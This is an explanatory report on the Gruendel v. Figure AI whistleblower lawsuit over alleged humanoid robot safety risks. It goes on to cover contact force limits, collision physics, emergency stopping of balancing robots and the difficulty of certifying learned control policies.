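# The Figure AI whistleblower lawsuit and the physical safety of AI-driven humanoid robots

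## The lawsuit: what Gruendel alleges and how Figure answers

Robert Gruendel, a robot safety engineer, was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, until it fired him on 2 September 2025. He filed a civil lawsuit, *Gruendel v. Figure AI*, on 21 November 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). Gruendel alleges that Figure fired him for warning its executives that the robots could fracture a human skull. Figure denies this and says that he performed poorly. No court has decided who is right, and almost everything public so far about what happened inside the company comes from Gruendel.

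### Figure and its robots

The entrepreneur Brett Adcock founded Figure in 2022 to build humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like humans, usually with two arms and two legs, so that they can work in places built for people. Most of the allegations concern Figure's second model, Figure 02, which the company introduced in August 2024 and tested at a BMW car plant in South Carolina. Figure 03, which has soft materials on its body and better cameras, followed in October 2025, a month after Gruendel left.

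The robots run on Helix, Figure's learned policy, which is a neural network trained on data that replaces motion rules written by engineers. Helix is a vision-language-action model, meaning it takes camera images and spoken or written instructions and outputs the robot's movements. Figure first aimed at factories and warehouses, but early in 2025 Adcock announced a faster push into homes and credited progress with Helix. In September 2025 Figure announced a funding round that valued the company at $39 billion, about fifteen times its value in early 2024.

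### From the hiring to the first warnings

Most readers learned of the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, through the press. CNBC reported it first. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* has the longest quotations, and Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post that draws on the filing, gives the most exact dates.

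Figure offered Gruendel the job in August 2024 and, by his account, told him that safety was a top priority. He had worked in robot safety for more than twenty years, including some at Amazon. After what the filing calls a soft start in September, he officially began as principal robotic safety engineer on 7 October 2024. He alleges that in his first week he found that Figure had no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. The only other person responsible for worker safety was an outside contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing.

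Management did respond at first. Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved a safety roadmap that Gruendel drew up. But Gruendel alleges that they also told him they disliked written product requirements, and that he replied that this was abnormal in machinery safety. Written requirements specify in advance what a machine must and must not do, and without them testers have nothing to compare their results with. Gruendel also alleges that a vice president told him the company would not carry out his safety measures because Adcock "would shoot us if we did it". Documents should exist for much of the rest of his account, but that remark rests on his recollection unless someone wrote it down.

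At the start of 2025 Adcock asked what it would take to put Figure's robots in the home. Gruendel was worried about the robots' strength and the unpredictability of the AI that controlled them. He wrote a second roadmap, published it inside the company and called a meeting, which Adcock did not attend. He then sent Adcock a shorter version and got no reply. *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* (周, 2026), a Chinese article that retells an October 2026 *Forbes* profile of Adcock, summarises the plan as requiring the robot to recognise what is near it and avoid hitting people or other living things. According to Mike Kalil, one of Gruendel's concerns was that the robots lacked reliable presence sensing, the ability to detect that a person is close by.

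Gruendel also claims that the company asked him to prepare a safety plan for prospective investors, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. He alleges that the investors liked the plan and that the leadership then cut it down. He warned his superiors that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent". Mike Kalil names Edelberg as the person who downgraded the commitments. The Rundown Robotics, a newsletter, summarized the suit as a claim that executives had buried safety warnings to fuel the $39 billion valuation.

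The timing of that cut is unclear. Gizmodo describes it before the July 2025 tests, while Mike Kalil places it after the funding round closed. Figure announced the round in mid-September, two weeks after dismissing Gruendel. If he objected to the cut while he still worked there, either the round or the cut must have come well before the announcement. This allegation also differs from the others because it concerns what Figure told investors, and it could be true even if the robots were harmless.

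### The tests, the refrigerator and the emergency stop

In July 2025 Gruendel measured how hard a Figure 02 robot could hit. He alleges that it moved at superhuman speed and struck with twenty times the force needed to cause pain. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. How reliable that comparison is depends on how he set up the test and which fracture value he used, and the press accounts explain neither.

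The day after the test, according to Gizmodo, the vice president of growth told Gruendel that he would get a raise of $10,000 a year and praised his "continued growth and impact at Figure". Mike Kalil dates the review containing this praise to 29 July. If both accounts describe the same message, the test took place on 28 July.

Gruendel then wrote to Adcock on Slack that the robot could inflict "severe permanent injury on humans". He says he got no answer. He next asked Edelberg for immediate action to keep staff away from the robots. He alleges that people were working close to them without the required barriers or training. He had also come to believe that near misses were happening and that nobody was tracking them. In one case a robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head.

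The best-known episode is another near miss. Gruendel alleges that a robot malfunctioned while an employee was standing next to it and struck a refrigerator, narrowly missing the employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (about 6 millimetres) deep in the stainless-steel door. That depth comes from a passage of the complaint that Gizmodo quoted word for word, and Notebookcheck and Mike Kalil give the same figure. Robotics and Automation News (2025), crediting the website Futurism, gave three quarters of an inch. At either depth, the gash is weak evidence of what the same blow would do to a person, since thin sheet steel and bone give way differently. If the episode happened as he describes, it would show that a robot could make a violent and unintended movement with someone inside its reach.

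As a remedy, Gruendel wanted an emergency stop, a control that a person can trigger to halt a machine, for the robots at Figure's own workplace. He also wanted it certified, meaning that someone would formally confirm that it works when needed. He alleges that the company supported the project for a while and then dropped the certification. The accounts do not give Figure's reasons, which may have been technical, since a walking robot can fall over when it loses power. Around the same time, an engineer who "did not like the aesthetic" had a physical safety feature removed from the robot. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a note by a French law firm, adds that nobody responsible for safety had approved the removal. None of the accounts identifies the feature, so an outsider cannot judge how much protection was lost.

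### The dismissal

Gruendel alleges that his authority in the company shrank from the middle of August. He was still putting his concerns in writing. According to DDG, his most detailed warnings covered the force of the robots and the end of the certification work, and he recommended that Figure keep a certified emergency stop and update its safety roadmap. Figure dismissed him a few days later, on 2 September. The man who had sent the praise and the raise five weeks earlier delivered the news and, by Gruendel's account, cited a "change in business direction".

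Several early reports say Gruendel warned the executives in September, including Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* in Futurism and a report in Robotics and Automation News. This can hardly be right, because September 1, 2025 was Labor Day and Gruendel lost his job on the first ordinary working day of the month. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) attributes a more careful version to Gruendel's lawyer, Robert Ottinger, in which the firing came in September, days after a safety complaint. The sequence that fits all the dates is a first written warning soon after the July test, further complaints in August and the dismissal at the start of September.

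Gruendel's case relies on the order of events. According to DDG, he brings three claims under California law: retaliation against an employee who discloses a suspected breach of the law, retaliation for a complaint about working conditions, and wrongful termination in violation of public policy. He asks for lost wages and benefits, damages for harm to his career, statutory penalties, punitive damages and his legal fees. All three claims depend on why Figure dismissed him. A jury could decide that he overestimated the danger and still find that the company punished him for speaking up, and a finding that the robots are dangerous would not by itself make the dismissal unlawful.

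### Figure's answer

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had "terminated" Gruendel "for poor performance" and that his allegations were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". The reply, as quoted in the press, denies the complaint as a whole and offers no impact measurements to counter Gruendel's. Companies facing a lawsuit commonly say little in public, so the reply's brevity is not evidence that Figure lacks a defence.

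Figure's explanation is hard to reconcile with two other facts, if Gruendel has them right. He received a favourable review and a raise at the end of July, and Figure first cited a change in business direction, which is not a criticism of his work. The explanation could still be true. Employers often give a departing employee a neutral reason to spare feelings or avoid a quarrel, and a manager's opinion can change in five weeks. The praise also came from the vice president of growth, who may not have been the best judge of safety engineering. Still, Figure would need to show what went wrong with his work between 29 July and 2 September, or that the review had been too kind. Records from those five weeks would be better evidence than anything either side has said so far.

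Figure can also point to Gruendel's own words. On 30 June 2025, about a month before the impact test, he posted on LinkedIn about the company's battery. He wrote that Figure's "safety-forward approach to product development consistently prioritizes the highest risks". He also said the company closely followed consensus standards, which are technical documents that industry and other experts agree on and that are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. He believed the result was the safest lithium-ion battery on the humanoid market.

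The post helps Figure because its first claim, about product development in general, does not sound like it came from a man who had been fighting his employers over safety since October. It also shows that Figure did serious safety work on at least one part of the robot, the battery. But good work on preventing battery fires is little evidence about the risk of an arm striking someone. Gruendel had also not yet run his impact test, and people promoting their employer's product on LinkedIn tend to hold back criticism. The post weakens the general impression that Figure was indifferent to safety more than it weakens the specific allegations of July and August.

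Parts of the complaint also help Figure. Gruendel says the company hired an experienced safety engineer, approved his first roadmap, asked him what a home robot would require and cooperated for a time on the emergency stop. He alleges that this willingness ended when safety began to conflict with speed or appearance.

### Where the case stands and what the coverage added

As of early December 2026, none of the claims had gone to trial, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Adcock. Press coverage up to that point mentions no ruling, settlement or trial date, and no formal answer or counterclaim from Figure. There may have been developments that went unreported, since court files often hold motions that no journalist writes about, and employment cases can move into private arbitration or settle quietly. In September 2026 Figure had most of its retired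 Figure 02s, the robots at issue, melted down at a Finnish steel mill to protect the details of its hardware, so few remain on which anyone could repeat the July 2025 test.

News of the suit spread quickly, but most reports drew on the complaint and the spokesperson's statement to CNBC, so the number of reports does not strengthen the allegations. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also lists the case. Its entry, *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), is a summary that an AI system generated from the news, with a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. The entry is dated 18 November, three days before Gruendel filed. It means only that the monitor picked up the story, and it cannot be cited as an official finding that the robots are dangerous.

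The 2026 profiles added some new material. 周 relays a comment made to *Forbes* by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who helped create the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Brooks thinks humanoids are still far from safe in a home and would not want one near his grandchildren. He has no part in the lawsuit, but he was speaking about humanoids in general and had no inside knowledge of Gruendel's tests.

Modern Robotics & A.I. supplied data on what the newer robots can do. In September 2026 Figure reported that Helix 2.5 had completed 237 of 420 household trials, or 56%, in 30 homes where it had not trained. Nobody outside the company has tested its home demonstrations. The 56% rate measures finished chores. It doesn't answer Gruendel's question about force, because a robot that stalls in front of a dishwasher fails the trial without endangering anyone. Adcock said in November 2026 that he hoped a robot could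 do several hours of chores in any home within six months, but that sales to consumers would have to wait until Figure had proven the robots safe and reliable.

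## How hard a robot may hit a person

Gruendel compared the force of a robot's blow with two thresholds, the force at which contact begins to hurt and the force that fractures an adult's skull. The rules for robots that work beside people use the first, which is far lower, so a blow that hurts is too hard even if it injures no one.

### Pain, pressure and being trapped

Engineers rely on the pain threshold partly because they have few alternatives. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a critical review of the contact limits by Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), notes that accurate data on mild injuries are largely missing, since most injury research has used corpses, crash dummies and reconstructed accidents. Pain normally starts before injury, so a robot that stays below the threshold should not injure anyone, but a blow above it may cause anything from brief pain to death.

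Force is the total push, measured in newtons (N). A one-kilogram bag of sugar resting on a hand presses on it with about 10 N. Pressure is force divided by the area of contact, so a push that is harmless from a padded forearm can break the skin if it comes from a screw head. There are therefore limits on both force and pressure, and a robot has to stay within both.

It also matters whether the person can move away. ISO, the international standards body, calls a contact transient if the body part can recoil, as when a robot knocks a hand aside in mid-air. It calls a contact quasi-static if the robot can clamp the body part against something else, as when it pins a hand to a worktop.

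Some contacts are hard to classify as either quasi-static or transient. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out in *ISO/TS 15066* that ISO defines quasi-static contact in one place by whether the person can recoil, and in another also by whether the force lasts. If a robot hits a hand lying on a table and instantly draws back, the contact meets the first definition but not the second. The choice of definition matters because the limits for transient contact are mostly twice as high.

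### Where the limits come from

Power and force limiting makes a robot safe to touch by keeping the force and pressure of any contact below set limits. ISO published those limits in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. The specification describes four ways for people and robots to work together, and power and force limiting is the only one that allows contact with a moving robot.

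Many of the numbers come from an experiment at the University of Mainz for DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. The researchers pressed a small plunger against 29 points on the bodies of 100 people, three times at each point, and recorded when it began to hurt. Older German recommendations supplied further force values. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, the pain threshold differs between people and in the same person from one time to another.

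The Mainz plunger pressed slowly, so the experiment did not measure blows. Other studies showed that tissue tolerates a brief load better, so ISO generally doubled the limits for contacts of less than half a second, but not for the skull, forehead or face. *Cobot Safety*, a vendor's guide, lists the skull as the stiffest region in the specification, at 150 newtons per millimetre (N/mm), which means it takes 150 N to press it in by one millimetre. The face is half as stiff, but its limits are especially low because of the sensory organs.

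The speed at which a robot can strike a person without exceeding the limits varies widely by body part. For a Franka Emika Panda, a light robot arm common in research, Zanella and colleagues calculated that this speed averages 2.2 metres per second (m/s) for the hands, 1.5 m/s for the chest, 0.28 m/s for the forehead and 0.22 m/s for the face.

In 2025 ISO copied the contact limits unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2, the part of its main industrial robot standard that covers complete installations. It also stopped describing robots themselves as "collaborative". The term now applies only to an application, meaning a particular robot doing a particular job in a particular place, because even a gentle arm can be dangerous when it holds a knife.

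These rules are written for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new editions and finds that Part 1, which covers the robot itself, now expressly excludes consumer products for domestic use and service robots that deal with the public. The 2016 specification has a similar restriction, though ISO adds that its principles may be useful elsewhere. The limits are therefore an obvious standard for a Figure 02 in a car plant, but a humanoid in a kitchen is outside their intended scope.

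### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot cannot know in advance how hard it will hit someone, but its controller can limit its speed. The specification links the two with a simple model of a collision, which Zanella and colleagues derive as follows:

1. Treat the robot as a mass *m*ᵣ moving at speed *v*, and the body part as a mass *m*ₕ at rest. Between them put a spring of stiffness *k*, which stands for the tissue.
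2. On contact the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. When both move at the same speed, the spring is at its shortest and the force at its peak.
3. Momentum is conserved, so by that moment the pair has lost kinetic energy of ½μ*v*², where 1/μ = 1/*m*ₕ + 1/*m*ᵣ.
4. The spring has stored that energy, which equals *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the peak force: *F* = *v*√(μ*k*).

Peak force is therefore proportional to speed, but only to the square root of stiffness and of the combined mass μ. It does not depend on how far the robot and the person bounce apart afterwards.

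The formula uses the robot's effective mass, which ISO approximates as half the mass of all the moving parts plus the mass of whatever the robot is carrying. Even this approximation can be hard to calculate. Only one of the four commercial arms that Kirschner and colleagues tested came with reliable figures from its maker for the masses of its joints. The true effective mass also changes with the robot's posture and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues warn that when the approximation is too low, it permits speeds that may be unsafe.

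An arm with 10 kg of moving parts and nothing in its hand has an effective mass of 5 kg. If it strikes a forehead, and assuming a head mass of 4.4 kg and a stiffness of 150 N/mm, the reduced mass μ is 2.34 kg and each metre per second of speed adds about 590 N. The arm reaches the assumed limit of 130 N at about 0.22 m/s, the speed of a slow reach, and twenty times that limit, 2,600 N, at about 4.4 m/s, or 16 km/h.

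For an arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg, Zanella and colleagues arrive at a forehead speed limit of about 0.20 m/s, and the inputs above give 0.21 m/s. Their speeds imply a head mass of about 4.5 kg and a force limit of about 120 N, both close to the inputs above.

For the head, though, the example is only an illustration, because the head can move on the neck and bone does not behave like a simple spring. ISO chose the model to keep people below the pain threshold, and the example applies it at 2,600 N, twenty times that threshold. The formula estimates the force, not whether the bone breaks.

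If the head is against a wall and cannot recoil, μ becomes the robot's mass. For the 5 kg arm, this raises the force by nearly half. For a heavy robot, the change is far greater. An effective mass of 50 kg moving at 1 m/s would exert about 2,700 N on a trapped head, slightly more than the light arm's blow at 4.4 m/s. ISO's method sets lower force limits for clamping but keeps the formula for a body that can recoil. Zanella and colleagues think this may underestimate the danger, especially for the neck, hands and arms.

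### Whether the complaint's two figures agree

Gruendel gives two figures for the force of a blow, twenty times the pain threshold and more than twice the force needed to fracture a skull. If both describe the same blow, the fracture force must be less than ten times the pain threshold, or less than 1,300 N using the forehead's limit of 130 N.

Commonly quoted fracture loads from tests on cadaver heads start at roughly 2,000 N for the thin bone at the side of the skull and 4,000 N for the forehead, when the striking surface measures a few square centimetres. A small, hard surface can break bone with less force, and a broad, flat one needs more. Zanella and colleagues note that the energy a skull absorbs before it breaks varies less from test to test than the peak force does, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for fracture force.

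Based on those values, a blow of 2,600 N might well fracture the side of the skull and would be less likely to fracture the forehead, but it is not twice the force needed to fracture either. Twice the force needed to fracture the forehead would be about 8,000 N, which is about sixty times the pain limit.

The choice of pain threshold could explain the mismatch, because the possible thresholds give very different results and the press accounts do not specify which one Gruendel used. The limits for the face and back in this table are inferred from the speeds in Zanella and colleagues.

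| Pain threshold | Twenty times as much | The skull must fracture below |
|---|---|---|
| Face, 65 N | 1,300 N | 650 N |
| Forehead, 130 N | 2,600 N | 1,300 N |
| Back, brief blow, 420 N | 8,400 N | 4,200 N |

The complaint's figures are consistent with each other, and with the force that usually fractures a forehead, if the limit is the one for a brief blow to the back. That limit would be a plausible choice for a general test of an arm that might hit someone's torso. But the blow would then have been far more than twenty times the limit for a head.

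Gruendel may also have measured pressure under a small contact area such as a knuckle, or used a fracture value for a small, hard striker. The two figures may come from different blows. The sensor may have been stiffer than a head, which would inflate the reading; *Cobot Safety* stresses that a measuring device must imitate the particular body region. The skull comparison is also the looser of the two claims, since the passage of the complaint that Landymore quotes describes the force as "approximately more than twice" what a fracture takes.

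The raw test record would settle most of these questions. It should show which part of the robot struck the sensor, its speed and effective mass, the sensor's area and stiffness, whether the sensor could recoil, and how the force changed over time. Gruendel would also need to name the pain limit and the fracture study he used. It matters just as much whether the robot could make that movement in ordinary operation or only under a special test program.

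Until then, the twenty-fold figure deserves more weight than the one about skulls, because he says he measured the force, and the limits are published. Even without the skull figure, people should not work beside a robot that can hit at twenty times the limit for any part of the body unless there are barriers or a dependable cap on its speed.

### What crash tests found

A robot can exceed the pain limit many times over without causing grave injury. In *Requirements for Safe Robots*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009) had a 14 kg research arm strike the head of a standard crash dummy at the crash-test centre of ADAC, the German automobile club. They tested five speeds from 0.2 to 2 m/s, with an effective mass of about 4 kg. All the injury scores for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the range that European car testers mark green.

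By the formula above, the fastest of those blows would have put more than 1,100 N on a human forehead, over eight times the pain limit. Haddadin and colleagues then tested heavier industrial robots and concluded that, by the usual measures of head injury, a robot of any mass poses no threat at up to about 2 m/s as long as the head can recoil. The formula helps explain this, since μ can never exceed the mass of the head, however heavy the robot. Haddadin's team considered the rules of the time needlessly strict; one way to comply with them was to limit the robot's speed to 0.25 m/s.

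The tests are of only limited help to Figure. The head injury scores mostly reflect the head's acceleration, and car engineers designed them for crashes at speeds that usually start at 10 m/s, so they are a poor guide to lesser injuries. The tests also went no faster than 2 m/s. If the robot in Gruendel's test moved at 4.4 m/s, it had almost five times the kinetic energy it would have had at 2 m/s.

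Haddadin and colleagues identified clamping as a major source of serious injury with heavy robots, and found that even a light arm can press dangerously hard when it is almost fully stretched. An American car workers' union had collected reports of robot injuries, most of which also involved clamping. Homes and workshops are full of walls, counters and door frames against which a robot can trap a person.

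### Whether strength itself is the danger

A robot that can fracture a skull will not necessarily do so. Cars can kill too, and people accept them because drivers, brakes and traffic rules mostly keep them from hitting anyone. ISO applies the same reasoning when it judges the application rather than the robot. But this reasoning holds only if something reliably keeps the robot slow or at a distance from people. Zanella and colleagues report that most industrial sites have no system that tracks people well enough to adjust a robot's speed to them. Without one, the speed has to be set for the worst case, a blow to a trapped face, which limits their robot arm to about 0.10 m/s. If Figure's staff worked as close to unfenced robots as Gruendel alleges, they had little protection from a machine that could fracture a skull.

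Useful work also requires force and speed. Holding a 10 kg box takes about 98 N, which is more than the limit for the face, and a hand moving at 0.10 m/s needs five seconds to cross half a metre. Zanella and colleagues estimate that always assuming the worst case reduces the permissible speed for a blow to the chest or back by around 94%. This is good evidence that blanket limits would make a robot nearly useless. It does less to excuse the blow described in the complaint, because a robot can lift a heavy box slowly, and the force of a blow depends mainly on speed.

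Makers can also reduce the danger by design, and the formula shows how much each measure helps. Halving the robot's speed halves the force, while halving the 5 kg effective mass lowers the force by less than a fifth if the head can recoil. Padding softens the contact and spreads it over a larger area. A foam layer with a stiffness of 50 N/mm would halve the force of the 4.4 m/s blow, but it would have to be thick enough to compress by 26 millimetres.

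Figure 03's soft materials act as padding. 1X, which makes a home humanoid called Neo, drives the joints with tendons, which lets designers keep heavy motors out of the moving limbs. Mechanically, both approaches should soften an impact, and Zanella and colleagues confirm that a robot with lighter links can safely move faster. Flexible joints are less certain to help. Haddadin and colleagues tested an arm whose joints were already fairly flexible, and found that making them more flexible barely weakened a blow to a rigid part of the body such as the head.

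Determining how much protection either robot offers requires impact tests, not just a description of its materials. Figure 03's softer coverings may make it less dangerous to users than its predecessor, but they are not evidence against the measurements Gruendel made on the earlier robot.

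## Stopping safely when a robot balances and its behaviour is learned

People near a robot that can hit hard enough to injure them depend on it stopping in time. A safe stop puts a machine in a state where it cannot hurt anyone and keeps it there until a person restarts it. For most machines that state is "off", but a humanoid switched off in mid-stride falls over.

### Three ways to stop a machine

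IEC 60204-1, the main standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories:

- **Category 0** cuts the power to the motors at once.
- **Category 1** brakes the machine under power, then cuts the power when it has stopped.
- **Category 2** brakes the machine and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine without power cannot start moving again, whatever its software does.

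A robot arm bolted to the floor can use any of the three stop categories. A dynamically stable robot, which stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance, falls over in a category 0 stop. A 60 kg robot whose centre of gravity drops by 75 centimetres releases about 440 joules, roughly nine times the energy of the 5 kg arm striking at 4.4 m/s. Someone who presses the stop button because the robot is too close may be standing where it lands.

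A Category 1 stop only delays the fall, unless the robot first moves into a posture it can hold without power. A Category 2 stop keeps the robot standing, but relies on the same motors, sensors and software that may have caused the emergency.

Agility Robotics, an American maker of warehouse humanoids, has its robot kneel when a person approaches. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, so cutting its power is much less dangerous. But kneeling takes time, and the robot must still have control of its legs when it begins.

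### The fail-passive gap

Engineers call a machine fail-passive if it is safe once its power is off. A walking robot is not fail-passive, and *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) coined the term "fail-passive gap" for this problem. The four researchers work for Siemens, which sells industrial safety equipment. They wanted to find out how much of a humanoid's stop they could certify with existing methods, and where those methods are insufficient.

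A Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, carried a one-inch cube between two stations in a partly enclosed cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, which detects anyone crossing a row of beams, guarded the open side. When someone broke the beams or pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop. The robot's own balancing software then had to bring it to a stop while keeping it upright.

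Functional safety is the discipline of showing that a protective function will work when needed, to a stated probability of failure. Siemens has published such a calculation for an ordinary emergency stop. It adds up the failure rates of the parts that detect the danger, decide to stop and carry out the stop, and arrives at 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 136 million hours. The parts that carry out the stop are a pair of heavy switches that cut the power. In the humanoid cell, the balancing software replaces these switches. It runs on a computer that is not built to safety standards, and nobody has established a failure rate for the software, so the total for the whole chain cannot be calculated.

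Ding and colleagues tested one kind of emergency on the real robot, the loss of its wireless link. They broke the link in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials. This is encouraging, but twelve trials are too few to rule out a failure chance as high as 22% per stop, at 95% confidence. They left most of the other planned tests, including a full measurement of stopping distances, to a later study.

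The stopping time also determines how far people must be from the robot. The usual formula multiplies the total stopping time by a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and adds a margin for the gaps between the light curtain's beams. Ding and colleagues give a worst-case time of about 1.1 seconds, including up to a second for the robot to stop. The curtain would therefore have to stand at least 1.76 metres from the robot, which is more than the width of the cell. Only about 16 centimetres of that distance is due to the delay in the electronics. The slowest of the twelve stops took longer than 1.1 seconds, and the robot may be walking towards the curtain, so the real distance should be larger.

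Braking harder may not help, because stopping too abruptly can tip the robot over. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the resulting stop to category 1. But if the power stays on so that the robot can keep balancing, the stop looks more like category 2, which does not qualify as an emergency stop.

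Gruendel alleges that Figure dropped its emergency-stop certification. If it did, and this was why, the company had even more reason to keep people away from the robot.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

A humanoid can stop safely from some positions but not from others. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict which positions are safe to stop from. They recorded a G1 taking objects from a conveyor and carrying them away. They then replayed moments from the recordings in a simulator, triggered a stop at each one, and noted whether the robot ended up standing without a fall or a collision. After each round of training, they sampled most densely where the network had made the largest errors.

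If the network predicts that a stop will soon become unsafe, the robot can stop while it is still safe to do so. On five new runs by the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the moments at which a stop would have failed. It recognised only 70.0% of the moments at which a stop would have worked, so it would often stop the robot unnecessarily. The correct answers came from simulated stops, so the test did not measure how often real stops fail. In many of the simulated failures, the robot stayed on its feet with its legs still, but its upper body hit something on the way to its resting pose.

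Sun and colleagues argue that a stricter setting, which caught more than 99% of unsafe moments in simulation, satisfies safety integrity level 2, the second of four grades in functional safety. This claim is too strong, because the 99% criterion applies to protective functions that have to act no more than about once a year. For one that acts often, the same grade requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and accuracy on a set of simulated examples is weak evidence of that. Three of the Siemens engineers behind the fail-passive study also worked on the monitor. In that study, they more cautiously describe the monitor's output as a probability, which is not a certifiable guarantee.

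Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, added a fallback for when a stop will not work. Their system estimates whether the robot can still stop upright. If not, it makes the joints resist movement, so that the robot sinks instead of trying to keep its balance. In simulation, 96.4% of 179,650 attempted stops succeeded, and most of the failures began at speeds between 2 and 3 m/s. In a separate simulated test, the system wrongly approved 31 of 797 stops that went on to fail.

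Long and colleagues triggered the stop on a real G1 near the riskiest moment of five movements, 30 times each. The hardest movement ended in failure in 28 of its 30 trials. The other four failed six times in 120 trials, and three of those failures came from the movement that the system rated easiest. These counts are uncertain because the researchers had not recorded the robot's posture, so they inferred the falls from the readings of the estimators they were testing.

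The two studies are useful because they treat falling as something to plan for. But a controlled fall protects a bystander only if the robot falls away from the person or lands softly enough to avoid injuring them, and neither study measured what a fall would do to someone.

### Why nobody can list what a learned policy will do

Figure's robots add a further difficulty because a neural network also balances them. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the version of Helix the company released in early 2026 has three layers. The top layer interprets the scene and the instructions, and the middle layer converts sensor data into target joint positions 200 times a second. The bottom layer, System 0, keeps the robot balanced and issues motor commands 1,000 times a second. Figure trained System 0 in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of human movement data, and says it replaced 109,504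 lines of hand-written code.

That much code would also be hard to check, but an engineer can search it for every line that commands an arm to move, work out when each line runs, and compare the result with a written requirement. System 0 consists of about ten million numbers, none of which stands for a rule such as "slow down near a person". The layers above it also take in camera images, which come in more variations than anyone could test. Engineers can test a learned policy on many examples, but they cannot list every situation it will meet or be sure that it will treat a new situation like a similar one it has already handled.

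It is hard to prove how rarely a learned policy fails, but this does not make it more dangerous than a hand-written one. System 0 may well recover from a stumble that the old code could not have handled.

### How much testing would be enough

Suppose that a robot fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ times per hour. The chance that it gets through *n* hours without such a failure is e^(−λ*n*). The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

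e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show that a robot has less than one dangerous failure per million hours, a company therefore needs about three million hours of operation without one. If one failure occurs, it needs about 4.7 million hours in total. Even at a rate of one per million hours, a million home robots each working two hours a day would have two dangerous failures a day on average.

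Figure could collect the hours faster than most companies. Adcock says it has well over a thousand robots, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would take 375 days to collect the hours. But the hours count only if the conditions resemble the intended use, with children, pets and visitors present if the robot is meant for homes. They also count only for the software that was running at the time, and Figure released both Helix 02 and Helix 2.5 in 2026. After each major update, the company would have to start again or show why the old hours still apply.

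Hours in simulation cost much less than hours on a real robot, but they are a good substitute only if the simulator matches reality. When Sun and colleagues gave the simulated floor more grip than it had in training, the share of unsafe moments their network caught fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. The robot had begun to trip in ways the network had not seen.

Figure's best-known test result is of a different kind. Helix 2.5 completed 56% of 420 household trials, in which robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels in homes Figure had rented in the San Francisco Bay Area. A version without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour completed only 9% (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Both versions had the same hardware and the same training data for the chores, according to 爱范儿's Chinese report on the release, *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

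According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a living room counted as tidy only when the robot had put away all 13 to 15 toys. Figure had trained the robots on the three chores in other places and with other objects, so the trials are good evidence that Helix can carry a skill over to a new place.

These results are very weak evidence about injuries. If each attempt took ten minutes, the experiment lasted 70 hours. Even if nobody was harmed in that time, that would rule out only rates above about one dangerous failure every 23 hours. Under the experiment's rules, an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety reasons. The number of such interventions among the 183 failures would be better evidence about danger than the success rate.

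### A certified layer around the policy

The standard solution is to put a separate, much simpler system between the policy and the motors, so that engineers don't have to certify the policy itself. The policy can command any movement, but this protective layer measures speed and force and holds them below fixed limits. If it detects a fault, it cuts the power. Because the layer has few parts and a narrow task, engineers can calculate its failure rate from data on its components, as Siemens did for its emergency stop. Demonstrating a rate that low by testing alone would take about 400 million hours.

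This works well for an arm on a fixed base. If the policy commands a punch at 4.4 m/s, the layer can limit the hand to a few tenths of a metre per second, regardless of what led to the command. It should also work for a humanoid's upper body on a wide, heavy, wheeled base that stays upright without power.

The method works only partly for a robot on two legs. A robot that stumbles may have to take a quick step or swing an arm to stay up, and a speed limit that blocks this movement could cause the fall. Developers could train the balancing network with the limits in place, but the robot would then have fewer ways to recover. A force limit on the joints also doesn't protect people from the robot's weight once it is falling. When the protective layer detects a fault, it can't just cut the power, because the robot could fall. It has to rely on the balancing software to bring the robot to a stand,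 so people's safety still depends on the software that the layer was supposed to make irrelevant to safety.

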